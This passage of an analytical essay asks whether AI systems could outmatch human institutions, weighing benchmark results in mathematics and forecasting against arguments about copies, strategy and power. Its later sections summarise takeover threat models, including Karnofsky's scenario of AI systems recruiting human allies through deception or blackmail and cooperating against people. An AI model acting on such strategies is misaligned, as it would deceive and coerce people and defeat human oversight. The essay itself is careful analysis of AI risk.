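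It is even harder for one person to match a group when the parts of the task require different professions. An aircraft needs engines, software and a safety certificate, and someone who is brilliant at one of these but ignorant of the others can't deliver an aircraft. Comparing the group with its best member then makes little sense, because that member would score zero on the whole task.

Institutions can also improve with practice. Stern (2017) reviews experiments in which people who had worked on mathematical problems in a group later did better alone on related problems than people who had always worked alone. Members of an organisation that lasts for decades can pass on methods to each other in this way, but strangers in a one-day experiment have little time to do so.

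A group does little better than a single expert when the work depends on one insight or decision. Adding people makes it more likely that someone has the right idea, but the best member's performance improves slowly as the group grows, and the group still has to recognise the idea. If anyone can check an answer, as in the letters-to-numbers puzzles, three people may get most of the benefit of working as a group. A group may gain nothing when nobody can check the answer. Mutual funds run by teams, for instance, have done no better than funds run by one manager, and sometimes worse.

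An AI system that beats the best individuals at short, self-contained problems is therefore probably close to beating a small committee at them too. It could still be far from matching an institution on work divided among thousands of people. Much scientific research involves both kinds of work, since one person may have the idea for an experiment that takes hundreds of people to run.

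## Has AI been measured against what institutions produce?

A programming or hacking contest gives every entrant the same problems and a deadline. A research discipline or a public agency chooses its own problems and has years instead of hours to work on them. It can also divide a job among specialists, buy equipment that no individual could afford, and build on records that go back further than anyone's career.

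A test that reproduced all of this would be enormous. Researchers have instead compared AI with particular things that institutions produce, such as forecasts and research papers, or tested it on problems that institutions have so far failed to solve, such as proving famous conjectures.

### Sixty-eight problems that mathematicians had not solved

Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that catalogues the problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counts 1,217 problems on the site, of which 652 were unsolved in August 2026. Bloom picked the 68 he thought most interesting and difficult for the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark. He chose only problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it.

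An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It has one try at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access, but it can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers.

Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. Astra's two solutions cost $218 and $247 and took about 15 hours each. At a 3% success rate, Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000.

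They also gave Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets. Across all its attempts, it solved five problems at least once:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

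The count of five includes every problem solved in at least one attempt, so it should not replace the benchmark score of two. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. Astra also completed 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems and solved none of them. As in the FrontierMath competition, repeated attempts helped on a few problems that were already within reach but not on most of the rest.

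Both figures were soon out of date. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's benchmark page, people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68. Many of those solutions came from a large set of proofs that OpenAI released that month. The 17 includes solutions from anyone, with any budget and with or without AI, so it is not a score for any one system.

The Lean requirement probably makes the scores too low. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem, on unit distances, was 18 pages long in ordinary mathematical prose. The Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the paper could cite. A model could therefore find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean.

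These scores are hard to compare with human performance because Bloom considered only problems that were still open. That sets the human union score to zero by construction, whereas in Cybench it is 100%. Any solution therefore beats the discipline on that problem, but the list leaves out the 565 problems in the catalogue that already had solutions. A fair comparison would start AI and the discipline on the same open problems on the same day and count what each solved from then on.

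### How hard had people tried?

In January 2026, after GPT-5.2 Pro solved one of the Erdős problems, Terence Tao warned against assuming that a problem stays open because it defeated everyone who attempted it. A problem can also stay open for fifty years because nobody attempted it. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* quotes him as saying that the problems vary in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude". Mathematicians have never seriously studied many of the easier ones.

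Bloom has made the same criticism of using his whole website as a benchmark. Many of the problems that AI solved first were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. The list of 68 is meant to exclude such problems. Adamczewski and Bloom say that most of the 68 have received a great deal of attention in the past few decades, though they acknowledge that the selection is personal. Seven, for example, are about Sidon sets, a favourite topic of both Erdős and Bloom.

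Mathematicians don't log the hours they spend on a problem, so evidence of their effort is indirect. Erdős offered larger prizes for problems he considered harder or more important. Published partial results are probably a better guide, because they show that someone made a serious attempt and how far they got.

Problem 1, which has an unusually long record, concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The powers of two have this property. For n = 4 they are 1, 2, 4 and 8, but 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work, and their largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, with the same fraction for every n. The largest number is 1/2 of 2ⁿ for the powers of two and 7/16 of 2ⁿ for the second example.

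Erdős posed the question in 1931. He and Leo Moser later proved that the largest number must be at least of the order of 2ⁿ/√n, which left open whether it could be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ. The best known construction had reduced that fraction to about 0.22. Astra proved that it can be made arbitrarily small, so the conjecture is false. Its cheaper solution took 27 hours.

This is good evidence that AI can solve a problem on which capable people had worked and made progress. It does not show that 27 hours of Astra equals 95 years of mathematics, because we don't know how much work people did on the problem in that time. Perhaps a dozen people worked on it for a few months each, or perhaps hundreds did. The same uncertainty applies to the results that OpenAI announced in August 2026 in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Those problems had seen no progress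 on the main result for at least a decade, but people may have tried and failed during that time or may not have been working on them.

### 372 problems out of 4,000

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of results from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes them as claimed solutions to 372 of about 4,000 open problems that OpenAI had given the model. OpenAI claims to have solved 63% of the 372 completely and special cases of another 27%. That would be about 234 complete solutions, or 6% of the problems the model tried.

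Mathematicians had spent large parts of their careers on some of these problems. Daily Maverick's *Has the kingdom of mathematics fallen?* (2026) reports that Matt Zaremsky had spent four years on the Boone–Higman conjecture, and that his group had made about one breakthrough a year. Alain Valette of the University of Neuchâtel said the release had wiped away the questions that guided 46 years of his work.

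OpenAI's model did this quickly and, apparently, cheaply. Each result took about as much computing power as three hours of the public ChatGPT Pro service, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If OpenAI made one attempt at each problem and failures cost as much as successes, the total would have been between $400,000 and $4 million. Even if a large share of the claims turn out to be wrong, it is hard to think of any group of mathematicians that has solved so many recognised open problems within weeks.

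Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, though Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in frontier mathematics. Accounts differ on how many of the results a computer has checked. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) gives 127, Leech and colleagues give 42% (about 156), and Daily Maverick gives about 300. At the time of Leech and colleagues' analysis, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems, and a correct proof of a slightly different statement would still pass the computer's check.

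The figure of 4,000 at least makes it possible to calculate an overall success rate, but OpenAI has not said which problems the model failed to solve. With that list, researchers could test whether the model succeeds less often on problems that mathematicians have worked on more. If it does not, the case that AI can do what the discipline could not would be much stronger. If nearly all the successes were on neglected problems, the release would mainly show that AI is good at solving problems that mathematicians had no time for.

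### The Riemann hypothesis

People have certainly tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture Bernhard Riemann made in 1859 about a function that describes how the prime numbers are distributed. It is one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for a proof.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had developed with an internal version of Claude. The Lean code is about 17 million lines long. The next day, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof of the classical hypothesis. They also checked that it proves the right statement, the step that was missing for OpenAI's October results. Eisenstadt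 and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had verified the work on his own computer.

This is the clearest case so far of AI helping to produce something that a whole discipline had failed to produce for generations. But Claude worked with Alpöge, who has a doctorate in mathematics from Princeton and had wanted to solve this problem since he was a student. By his account, he steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his knowledge of some of the mathematics. The result is therefore evidence of what an expert and an AI system can do together. It doesn't show what Claude would have done without him, or how many other approaches the two of them tried first.

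An AI system that solves an open problem has gone further than the discipline had, but it has also built on the discipline's work, so the discipline is on both sides of the comparison. Sutherland points out that the proof builds on the work of many mathematicians who studied the hypothesis, and on the field that translates mathematics into computer-checkable form. Astra likewise relied on earlier work, in its case 476,000 papers.

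### Choosing what to prove

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, writes that AI systems have recently become superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems. For that activity the description seems fair, at least when the reference is any individual mathematician. A discipline does more than answer questions from a list, though.

Adamczewski and Bloom note that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They quote Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to work out which lemmas (intermediate results in a larger proof) he needs than to prove them. In every comparison so far, people supplied the problem. Erdős and his contemporaries wrote the 68 conjectures, OpenAI posed the 4,000 problems, and Riemann formulated his hypothesis.

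Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”* gives an example of what this leaves out. In the mid-2000s, mathematicians and engineers worked out how to reconstruct an image from far fewer measurements than anyone had thought necessary, which greatly shortened MRI scans. Someone first had to suspect that this was possible and ask under what conditions. The mathematician who wrote the article believes that current AI models would not have known to ask. This is an untested opinion, but a benchmark of existing conjectures can't disprove it.

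Mathematicians also want to understand why a result is true. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes Tao on the Riemann proof: "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did." That may change as people study it, but so far the proof has answered the question without giving mathematicians the new methods they had expected a proof to bring.

### Pooled forecasts

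Forecasting allows a more even comparison, because people and AI systems can predict the same events before anyone knows the outcome. The usual measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

If three people give an event a 50%, 70% and 90% chance and it happens, their Brier scores are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average about 0.12. Lower is better, and the average of their forecasts, 70%, scores 0.09. An averaged forecast never scores worse than the average of its members' scores, so a pool is harder to beat than a typical forecaster.

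ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI models mainly with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accuracy. In October 2025 the institute reported a difficulty-adjusted Brier score (lower is better) of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best AI model, GPT-4.5. Much stronger models have come out since, so this result doesn't settle who is ahead in late 2026.

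Prediction platforms such as Metaculus pool forecasts from larger, less carefully selected groups. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), Halawi, Zhang and colleagues compared an AI system with the pooled forecasts on several platforms. The system's Brier score was 0.179 and the crowds' was 0.149, where lower is better. The system could read news articles, some of which may have reported the crowds' views.

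Unlike a one-off team, a pool of forecasters has a long record and a method for combining judgements. But its members all answer the same questions, written by someone else, with little division of labour. An AI that beat the pool would have beaten a well-run crowd, whereas an intelligence agency also has to collect information that isn't public and decide which questions are worth asking.

### Weather forecasts

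The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts is an institution supported by dozens of countries. It combines observations from satellites, aircraft and weather stations with a physics-based model that runs on a supercomputer. Its forecasts are a reference that thousands of people have improved over decades.

*Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) compared GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, with the main forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. GraphCast was more accurate on 90% of 1,380 combinations of weather variable, altitude and time ahead, and it produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single machine.

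GraphCast learned from the Centre's own reconstruction of 39 years of past weather. To make a forecast, it also needs an estimate of the current weather, which comes from the same kind of system that it outperformed. It therefore replaced one step in the Centre's work, calculating future weather from current weather, but it still depends on observations and on the work of combining them into a consistent picture of the atmosphere.

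The Centre then adopted the method, and in February 2025 it began running its own AI model operationally alongside the physics-based one. A newer AI model that outperforms the Centre's forecasts may now be outperforming another AI model, and the Centre can adopt that improvement too.

### Research and whole organisations

Research papers are closer to the full range of a scientist's work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and the authors were judging work on questions they had already answered in their own way. Still, the test includes an expert's judgment of whether the finished work answers the question, which Lean can't check.

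Adamczewski and Bloom describe a project called First Proof, which had a more encouraging result for AI. Its ten problems came from mathematicians' own research, and the contributors had solved them but not published the proofs. The organisers ran four AI systems, and expert referees reviewed the answers without knowing who had written them. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. That count combines the results of all four systems, so the best single system may have done worse.

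The difference between the two results fits the pattern in mathematics. First Proof gave the systems an exact statement to prove, while open-ended research requires deciding which experiments to run and what would count as an answer. The small number of cases and the different fields could also explain the difference.

None of these comparisons measures AI against a working organisation on its whole task. The weather centre's task includes maintaining the flow of observations, deciding which errors to work on next, and delivering a forecast every day even when a satellite fails. GraphCast's 1,380 scores measure only the accuracy of the final forecast.

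## Which reference matters for the claim that AI could outmatch human institutions?

Without a direct test, people who think AI could outmatch institutions have to argue from smaller comparisons. They usually start with a system that equals or beats individual people, then ask what would happen if it ran much faster or in enormous numbers. Critics reply that the power of institutions depends little on how clever any one person is.

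### Five versions of the claim

The claim that AI could outmatch human institutions can be broken into five steps:

1. AI beats each individual at a task. Nobody who works alone does better.
2. AI beats the best team on a bounded task. The people can now divide the work and correct each other, though only within a fixed time.
3. AI beats a field's union score, which is hard if the entrants have different specialities.
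4. AI outperforms one institution at that institution's own work. The task now lasts for years, and includes choosing the problems and finding the money.
5. AI outmatches all institutions together while they use AI themselves. They can now adapt, join forces and fight back.

Sometimes a single AI result passes more than one human reference. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), a list of objections to the argument that AI threatens humanity's survival, gives the example of mathematics problems graded by difficulty. If several people can solve problems at level 9 but nobody can solve one at level 10, then society can't solve one either. The first AI system to solve a level 10 problem therefore passes the best individual and all of society at once. The 2026 AtCoder algorithm final was similar, since the best human score and the union score were the same.

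The last step also involves a different kind of power. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) distinguishes "power to", the ability to bring about a result, from "power over", the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't. A weather model that forecasts more accurately than a national weather service has more power to forecast, but no power over the service, which can switch it off. An AI system that outmatched all institutions against their will would need power over them.

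### Speed, numbers and quality

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described three ways a mind could far exceed ours. Speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. Collective superintelligence consists of many minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing group. Quality superintelligence thinks better, so it has ideas that faster or more numerous human minds would miss.

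Organisations already have something like the collective form of superintelligence. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, notes that a corporation can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. But no amount of hiring would let it write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to discover general relativity where Einstein succeeded. The economist Glen Weyl argues in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years as a collective system. Bostrom reserves the term for something much more powerful than present human groups, so he and Weyl disagree partly about what "superintelligence" means.

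Quality is the hardest form to test. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman compare speed to a processor's clock rate and the collective form to many processors running in parallel, but find quality poorly defined. The closest available test is a problem that a whole field has seriously tried and failed to solve.

Institutions draw strength from having many workers, and an AI system could beat them by having more. It could also think faster or better than anyone an institution could hire, which matters most for work where extra staff add little.

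### Three hundred million remote workers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky bases his argument on the number of AI systems. He assumes that these systems will be about as capable as people, not vastly more so, and that they all want to overthrow humanity. He leaves open why they would want this and asks only whether they could succeed.

His example is a system that can do more or less anything a person can do remotely from a computer. Using a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and assuming that such a system arrives around 2036, he estimates that training it takes 10³⁰ arithmetical operations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ per second. The developer could then use the same amount of computing to run copies:

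10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

That is 300 million copies running for one year each, which is more than a thousand times the staff of Google and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on the same hardware.

Even if Karnofsky's figure were a hundred times too high, there would still be three million copies, more than all the active and reserve members of the US armed forces. Genewein and colleagues set the bar for superintelligence at tens of thousands of experts working for ten years, or at least 100,000 expert-years. Karnofsky's original number of copies would supply about 3,000 times as much labour in one year.

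The premise that each copy is a complete remote worker is much more doubtful than the arithmetic. Such a worker can handle vague instructions, remember why the team rejected a plan last month, and persuade a supplier to deliver early. Beating experts on short, well-defined tasks doesn't show that an AI can do all this. The best AI results can also take far more computing than one ordinary copy uses. NVIDIA's system used up to 760 chips at a time to outscore every student at the 2026 informatics olympiad. If AI needs that much hardware to match the best people, a developer could run many ordinary workers or a few exceptional ones, but not 300 million exceptional ones.

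### Do the copies add up?

Running more copies of an AI system helps a lot when the job splits into different pieces. A million copies can read a million contracts, and it hardly matters that they think alike. Extra copies help much less when they all attempt the same hard problem or make the same judgement, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

For numerical estimates, the loss is easy to calculate. Suppose that n copies are equally accurate and that the errors of any two have correlation ρ. Averaging their estimates is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

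effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.1, ten copies are worth about five independent estimates, a hundred are worth nine, and a million are worth ten. If ρ is 0.5, any number of copies is worth at most two. Human experts also share errors, since they read the same textbooks, but an institution can hire people from different backgrounds. Repeated runs of GPT-5 on FrontierMath showed a similar overlap, solving many of the same problems.

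A shared error also makes checking less useful. If every copy misreads a safety regulation, the copy that reviews a factory design will miss the mistake made by the copy that designed it. A developer can reduce this risk by having a different model do the review, though models trained on similar data may still share some mistakes.

However, copies may be much better than people at working together. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argues in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* that an AI system could add perfectly cooperative copies of itself as more computing power becomes available. Employees have to explain their ideas to each other in words, and they compete for promotion. Copies would avoid much of the resulting process loss. But copies with different instructions or information could still work at cross purposes. A comment on the AISafety.info article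 distinguishes minds that merely run in parallel from minds whose work someone has organised, and even three hundred million workers would need to be organised to form an institution.

So Karnofsky's figure is a fair measure of how much divisible work the copies could do, but it greatly overstates how much better they would be at finding one insight.

### Aircraft and Go

Yudkowsky uses examples to explain where corporations are strong. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could alone. But if a company the size of Microsoft had tried to play Go in 2010, it could have done little more than pick its strongest player, and it would have lost to the world champion. He also cites Kasparov's win against the World Team.

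He thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design. In his view, companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee, and often seem worse than their chief executive. They have no known way of combining many people's strategic judgement into something better. They are also no faster than their employees, and can't redesign their employees' brains. An AI system that was a better strategist than any individual would then be a better strategist than any company, even if it knew less about building aircraft than Boeing does.

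If he is right, the best individual is the reference that matters most for strategy. But he offers examples rather than data, and strategy includes several jobs that can be divided among many people. Before a general chooses where to attack, thousands of people may have counted the enemy's trucks, translated intercepted messages and worked out how much fuel the army needs. The general's choice is like a move in Go, but a genius without that information could easily choose worse.

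AI copies could do much of that preparatory work too, if they had access to the satellites and the messages. Institutions therefore have an advantage in the part of strategy that can be divided up only if they have information or staff that the AI system lacks.

### How much better can a strategist be?

Barak and Edelman agree with Yudkowsky that exceptional intelligence matters less to a company's strategy than to its engineering, but they draw the opposite conclusion. They think the limit comes from the unpredictability of real economies and societies, not from human brains, so even a far superior mind could not plan much further ahead than we can.

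To illustrate their argument with an invented example, suppose that the error in a forecast doubles every month until the forecast is useless. A forecaster whose better skill or data halves the starting error can see one month further. Even cutting that error to a thousandth would extend the forecast by only about ten months, because 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000.

They therefore expect AI to be a great engineer but a less impressive chief executive. An engineer can test a bridge or software soon after finishing it, but no one can judge a ten-year strategy until years later. This also makes it harder to train an AI system on long-term strategy, because success depends on a long sequence of actions and the system gets very little feedback about which ones were good.

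Barak and Edelman cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests as evidence that leadership depends less on cognitive skill. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 0.85 standard deviations above the mean and mayors averaged 0.6, compared with 1.2 for doctors and 1 for economists. Barak and Edelman argue that if cognitive skill were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean.

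The numbers show that people can become chief executives without very high test scores, but not that such scores wouldn't help. In the same data, chief executives' average score rises with company size, from 0.4 at firms with 10 to 24 employees to 0.85 at the largest. Many people with high scores may prefer medicine. The range of human scores is also weak evidence about a system far outside it.

The division between short-term engineers and long-term leaders is also somewhat too neat. A reader commenting on Barak and Edelman's essay pointed out that scientists pursue long-term plans too. The mathematician Richard Hamilton, for example, had an outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture, but it was not at all obvious that the outline would be useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof.

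The disagreement is about headroom, Grace's term for how much room a task leaves for improvement above human level. Tic-tac-toe has none because a careful person already plays it perfectly, but Go had plenty. Grace guesses that most important tasks have a lot, but says this isn't obvious. She also points out that even a small advantage can be enough in a contest, where the aim is only to beat the opponent.

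A strategist may be able to win such a contest by noticing changes and responding to them before anyone else, without predicting the next ten years. Speed helps with that however chaotic the world is. Barak and Edelman's argument, which is strong against an AI system that wins through one brilliant plan, is therefore weaker against a system that wins by constantly revising ordinary plans faster than its rivals can.

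### The genius in the Stone Age

Grace's most important objection is that people don't owe their power to individual intelligence. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean because he has inherited the discoveries of everyone who lived between them, along with banks and the internet.

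It would follow that being somewhat smarter than any person doesn't give an AI system technology somewhat better than society's. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years. It still took years with John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant scientists of the century, working on it. Grace writes that expecting a slightly superhuman system to build better weapons than such a project is wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

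This is a strong reason not to equate beating the best individual with beating an institution. It does not refute Karnofsky, because his argument starts with hundreds of millions of systems. Grace accepts that a large set of AI systems could achieve what a single one couldn't, and that the outcome depends on how much thinking they can do in total. She also expects AI systems to be better than people at coordinating and at absorbing what humanity has written. Alice was at a disadvantage because she had nobody to learn from, whereas an AI system that has read the internet starts closer to Bob's position.

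But it starts without some of what Bob has. Some knowledge exists only in habits or equipment. A factory embodies its designers' decisions, and its owner benefits from them without being able to explain them. Bob also has legal rights and a bank account. Grace expects AI systems to do most of their work for human owners, who would sell the results and keep the proceeds. AI labour would then make some people and companies richer without giving the AI systems any power of their own.

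AI might outmatch human institutions by running firms that compete with them. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, expects automated firms to outcompete others in normal capitalist ways, rather than one AI system to outthink everyone. A firm run entirely by AI would have customers, contracts and capital, so the right comparison for it is a rival firm, not the rival's best employee.

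### Corporations and governments

Grace also tests the whole argument for catastrophe by replacing "AI system" with "corporation". Corporations pursue goals, their goals differ from what people want, and they can do far more than any individual. If those facts were enough to predict disaster, corporations should have taken control of the future from the rest of us. They cause serious problems, but few people expect them to end humanity, so the original argument must depend on some difference between AI systems and corporations.

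Yudkowsky suggests several ways AI systems might differ from corporations. Corporations consist of people, who would mostly refuse to take part in their own destruction. Executives worry about prison even if the company would profit from a crime. A corporation also faces governments and rivals that think as fast as it does. An AI system might be faster than all of them, and its copies might share its goals. These differences would answer Grace's argument if future AI systems had them, but a comparison with corporations can't show that they will.

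Another reply is that corporations are the wrong comparison because governments are more powerful. The governments of the United States and China are much larger than any company. Governments also have a far less reassuring record than corporations. They have built nuclear arsenals and come close to using them, and some have seized enormous power over their own people, with disastrous results.

Corporations may even have a better record because governments restrain them. No government would let a company keep nuclear weapons, for example. Still, no government has ever ruled everyone or lasted forever, partly because other governments were strong enough to resist. The history of organisations is some evidence that a powerful organisation with bad goals can do great harm and that equally powerful rivals can usually contain it, but it includes no example of an organisation without such rivals.

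In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) contend that each of Grace's objections either has an answer in existing work or disappears if the argument for AI risk changes slightly. Some do disappear this way. For example, the Manhattan Project doesn't count against an argument that starts with a population of AI systems, but anyone making that argument has to defend assumptions about copying and coordination that an argument about a single superintelligence wouldn't need.

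### Intelligence and authority

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that power matters more than intelligence for judging AI's effects. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. dkalish explains in *Existential and/or Normal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor deny that greater capability automatically brings greater power, and that they look to institutions and regulation for safety. A later guide on their site, AI as Normal Technology, describes a long causal chain between improvements in AI and effects on society.

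Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that intelligence is too poorly defined to compare across species on a single scale. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress, replies that size is also hard to define. It argues that we could debate whether a long, thin snake is larger than a person, but nobody doubts that a jumbo jet is larger than a person.

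That is a good defence of the word "superintelligence" for extreme cases, but it doesn't answer the point about power. A system could be vastly more intelligent than a government and still have no army, money or legal standing. Patel notes that physicists don't run the world. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty. Presidents are powerful because millions of people accept their authority. If intelligence simply meant the ability to achieve one's goals, Stalin would count as the most intelligent person who ever lived.

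Grace makes a similar observation about ordinary people. Someone with an IQ of 130 can expect to earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average intelligence. Grace doubts that people are too similar for such comparisons to reveal much, since the gap in playing strength between the best and worst chess players is large even on a scale that runs from random moves to the champion. But the earnings figure covers only a narrow band of human ability, so it is weak evidence about systems well above that band.

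An AI system can't gain authority by reasoning alone, because authority exists only if people recognise it. But it might get people to act on its behalf. Cold Takes lists ways in which AI systems could recruit human allies, including deception, blackmail and honest offers of better treatment after a takeover. The allies could then rent property and computers in their own names.

People may also hand over authority voluntarily. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51% of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. Officials who check the AI's advice keep their authority, but that authority becomes mostly formal if they almost always follow the advice because checking takes too long.

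Narayanan and Kapoor expect this transfer to be slow where mistakes are dangerous. They reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant would commit another crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. The AI Futures Project thinks they looked at the most cautious organisations, and that the boldest will determine how quickly the transfer happens. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without a hospital having decided that they should. These findings are compatible because individuals can adopt AI quickly while their organisations, which hold most of the authority, keep their old procedures.

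### What thinking can't speed up

Money is easier to replace than authority, since a system that does valuable work can earn it, assuming that its owner lets it keep any. Physical experiments are a more stubborn limit. Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, gives the gain from speeding up only part of a job:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Here f is the share of the time spent thinking, and s is how many times faster the AI system thinks. If a drug takes ten years to develop, four of thinking and six of trials, an AI system that thinks a thousand times faster would finish in just over six years. In a field where 99% of the time is spent thinking, perhaps pure mathematics, the same system would finish about 91 times faster.

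Narayanan and Kapoor expect limits like this in much of science and government, because new knowledge often requires experiments on people or organisations, which society will restrict. They give the example of self-driving cars, which needed more than two decades of gradual testing on real roads, whereas the program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan adds that AI systems will often have to learn to handle unusual cases while doing real tasks inside real organisations.

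The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. If future AI systems learn at least as much from each example as people do, they won't need decades of data. They could also learn about society from the hundreds of millions of conversations people have with ChatGPT every day.

This answers the objection about driving better than the objection about drugs. An efficient learner needs fewer driving lessons, but a five-year drug trial takes five years however clever its designer is. A better scientist could still spend less time on trials, as well as on thinking, by choosing the right drug at the first attempt or finding an early sign that it works. Nobody knows how much time this could save, and the amount probably varies a great deal between fields.

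AI is therefore most likely to outmatch institutions in work where nearly all the effort is thinking and a computer can check the answer. It is much less likely to do so where institutions control a laboratory, a patient population or a legal power, unless they give AI access to it.

### When the defenders have AI too

Most human baselines come from people who worked without AI, but institutions will use AI too as it improves. Barak and Edelman argue that a rogue system would have to be stronger than future humanity with all its AI tools, not just humanity today. Grace makes the same point about art. An AI system that made pictures by itself would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist using AI in late 2022.

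Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other made up entirely of AI. Barak and Edelman expect the all-AI firm to have little advantage because they think most of the benefit comes from the engineers. Defenders could also use AI to write provably secure software that would be harder for another system to break into.

Chess is a less encouraging precedent. Barak and Edelman note that teams of people and computers consistently beat computers alone in the 1990s and 2000s. But they know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, presumably because the human partner no longer added anything. If the same thing happened in management, a human chief executive would slow the firm down, and the firm would keep one for trust or accountability rather than performance.

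Chess has fixed rules and no customers, so the change might take far longer in other fields or never happen. But chess shows that the result of comparing AI alone with people using AI can change within a few years.

Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes that spreading AI across many companies and governments won't create a balance of power that protects people if the AI systems have goals of their own and cooperate with each other against people. The defenders' own systems would then be part of the other side, so acquiring more of them would leave the defenders worse off.

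The value of defensive AI therefore depends on its reliability. If the systems are dependable, institutions become much harder to defeat every year, and a victory over unaided people is little evidence of whether AI could defeat them. But adding more systems could weaken the defenders if the systems might all fail or defect together. The shared errors that limit an attacker's copies would also affect the defender's.

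In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) criticise writers who treat artificial general intelligence as a substance that dissolves human institutions and leaves only progress. Institutions are likely to change as they adopt AI, and some may gain from it. The strongest version of the claim that AI could outmatch human institutions therefore has to specify which institutions it means and which AI systems they use.

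### The right test for each claim

If Yudkowsky is right that adding people doesn't improve strategic judgement, the best individual is the right reference for his point about strategy. Karnofsky's argument requires comparing AI with individual experts across nearly everything a remote worker does, and measuring what each copy costs and how much a thousand copies achieve together. For both arguments, unaided people are the wrong reference once the opposing institution uses AI.

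| Claim | Reference that would test it | Conditions for a fair test |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats each individual at a task | The best available individuals | New problems, and the same number of attempts for both sides |
| AI beats the best team on a bounded task | A team whose members have worked together before | The same deadline, with a limit on total cost so that running more copies isn't free |
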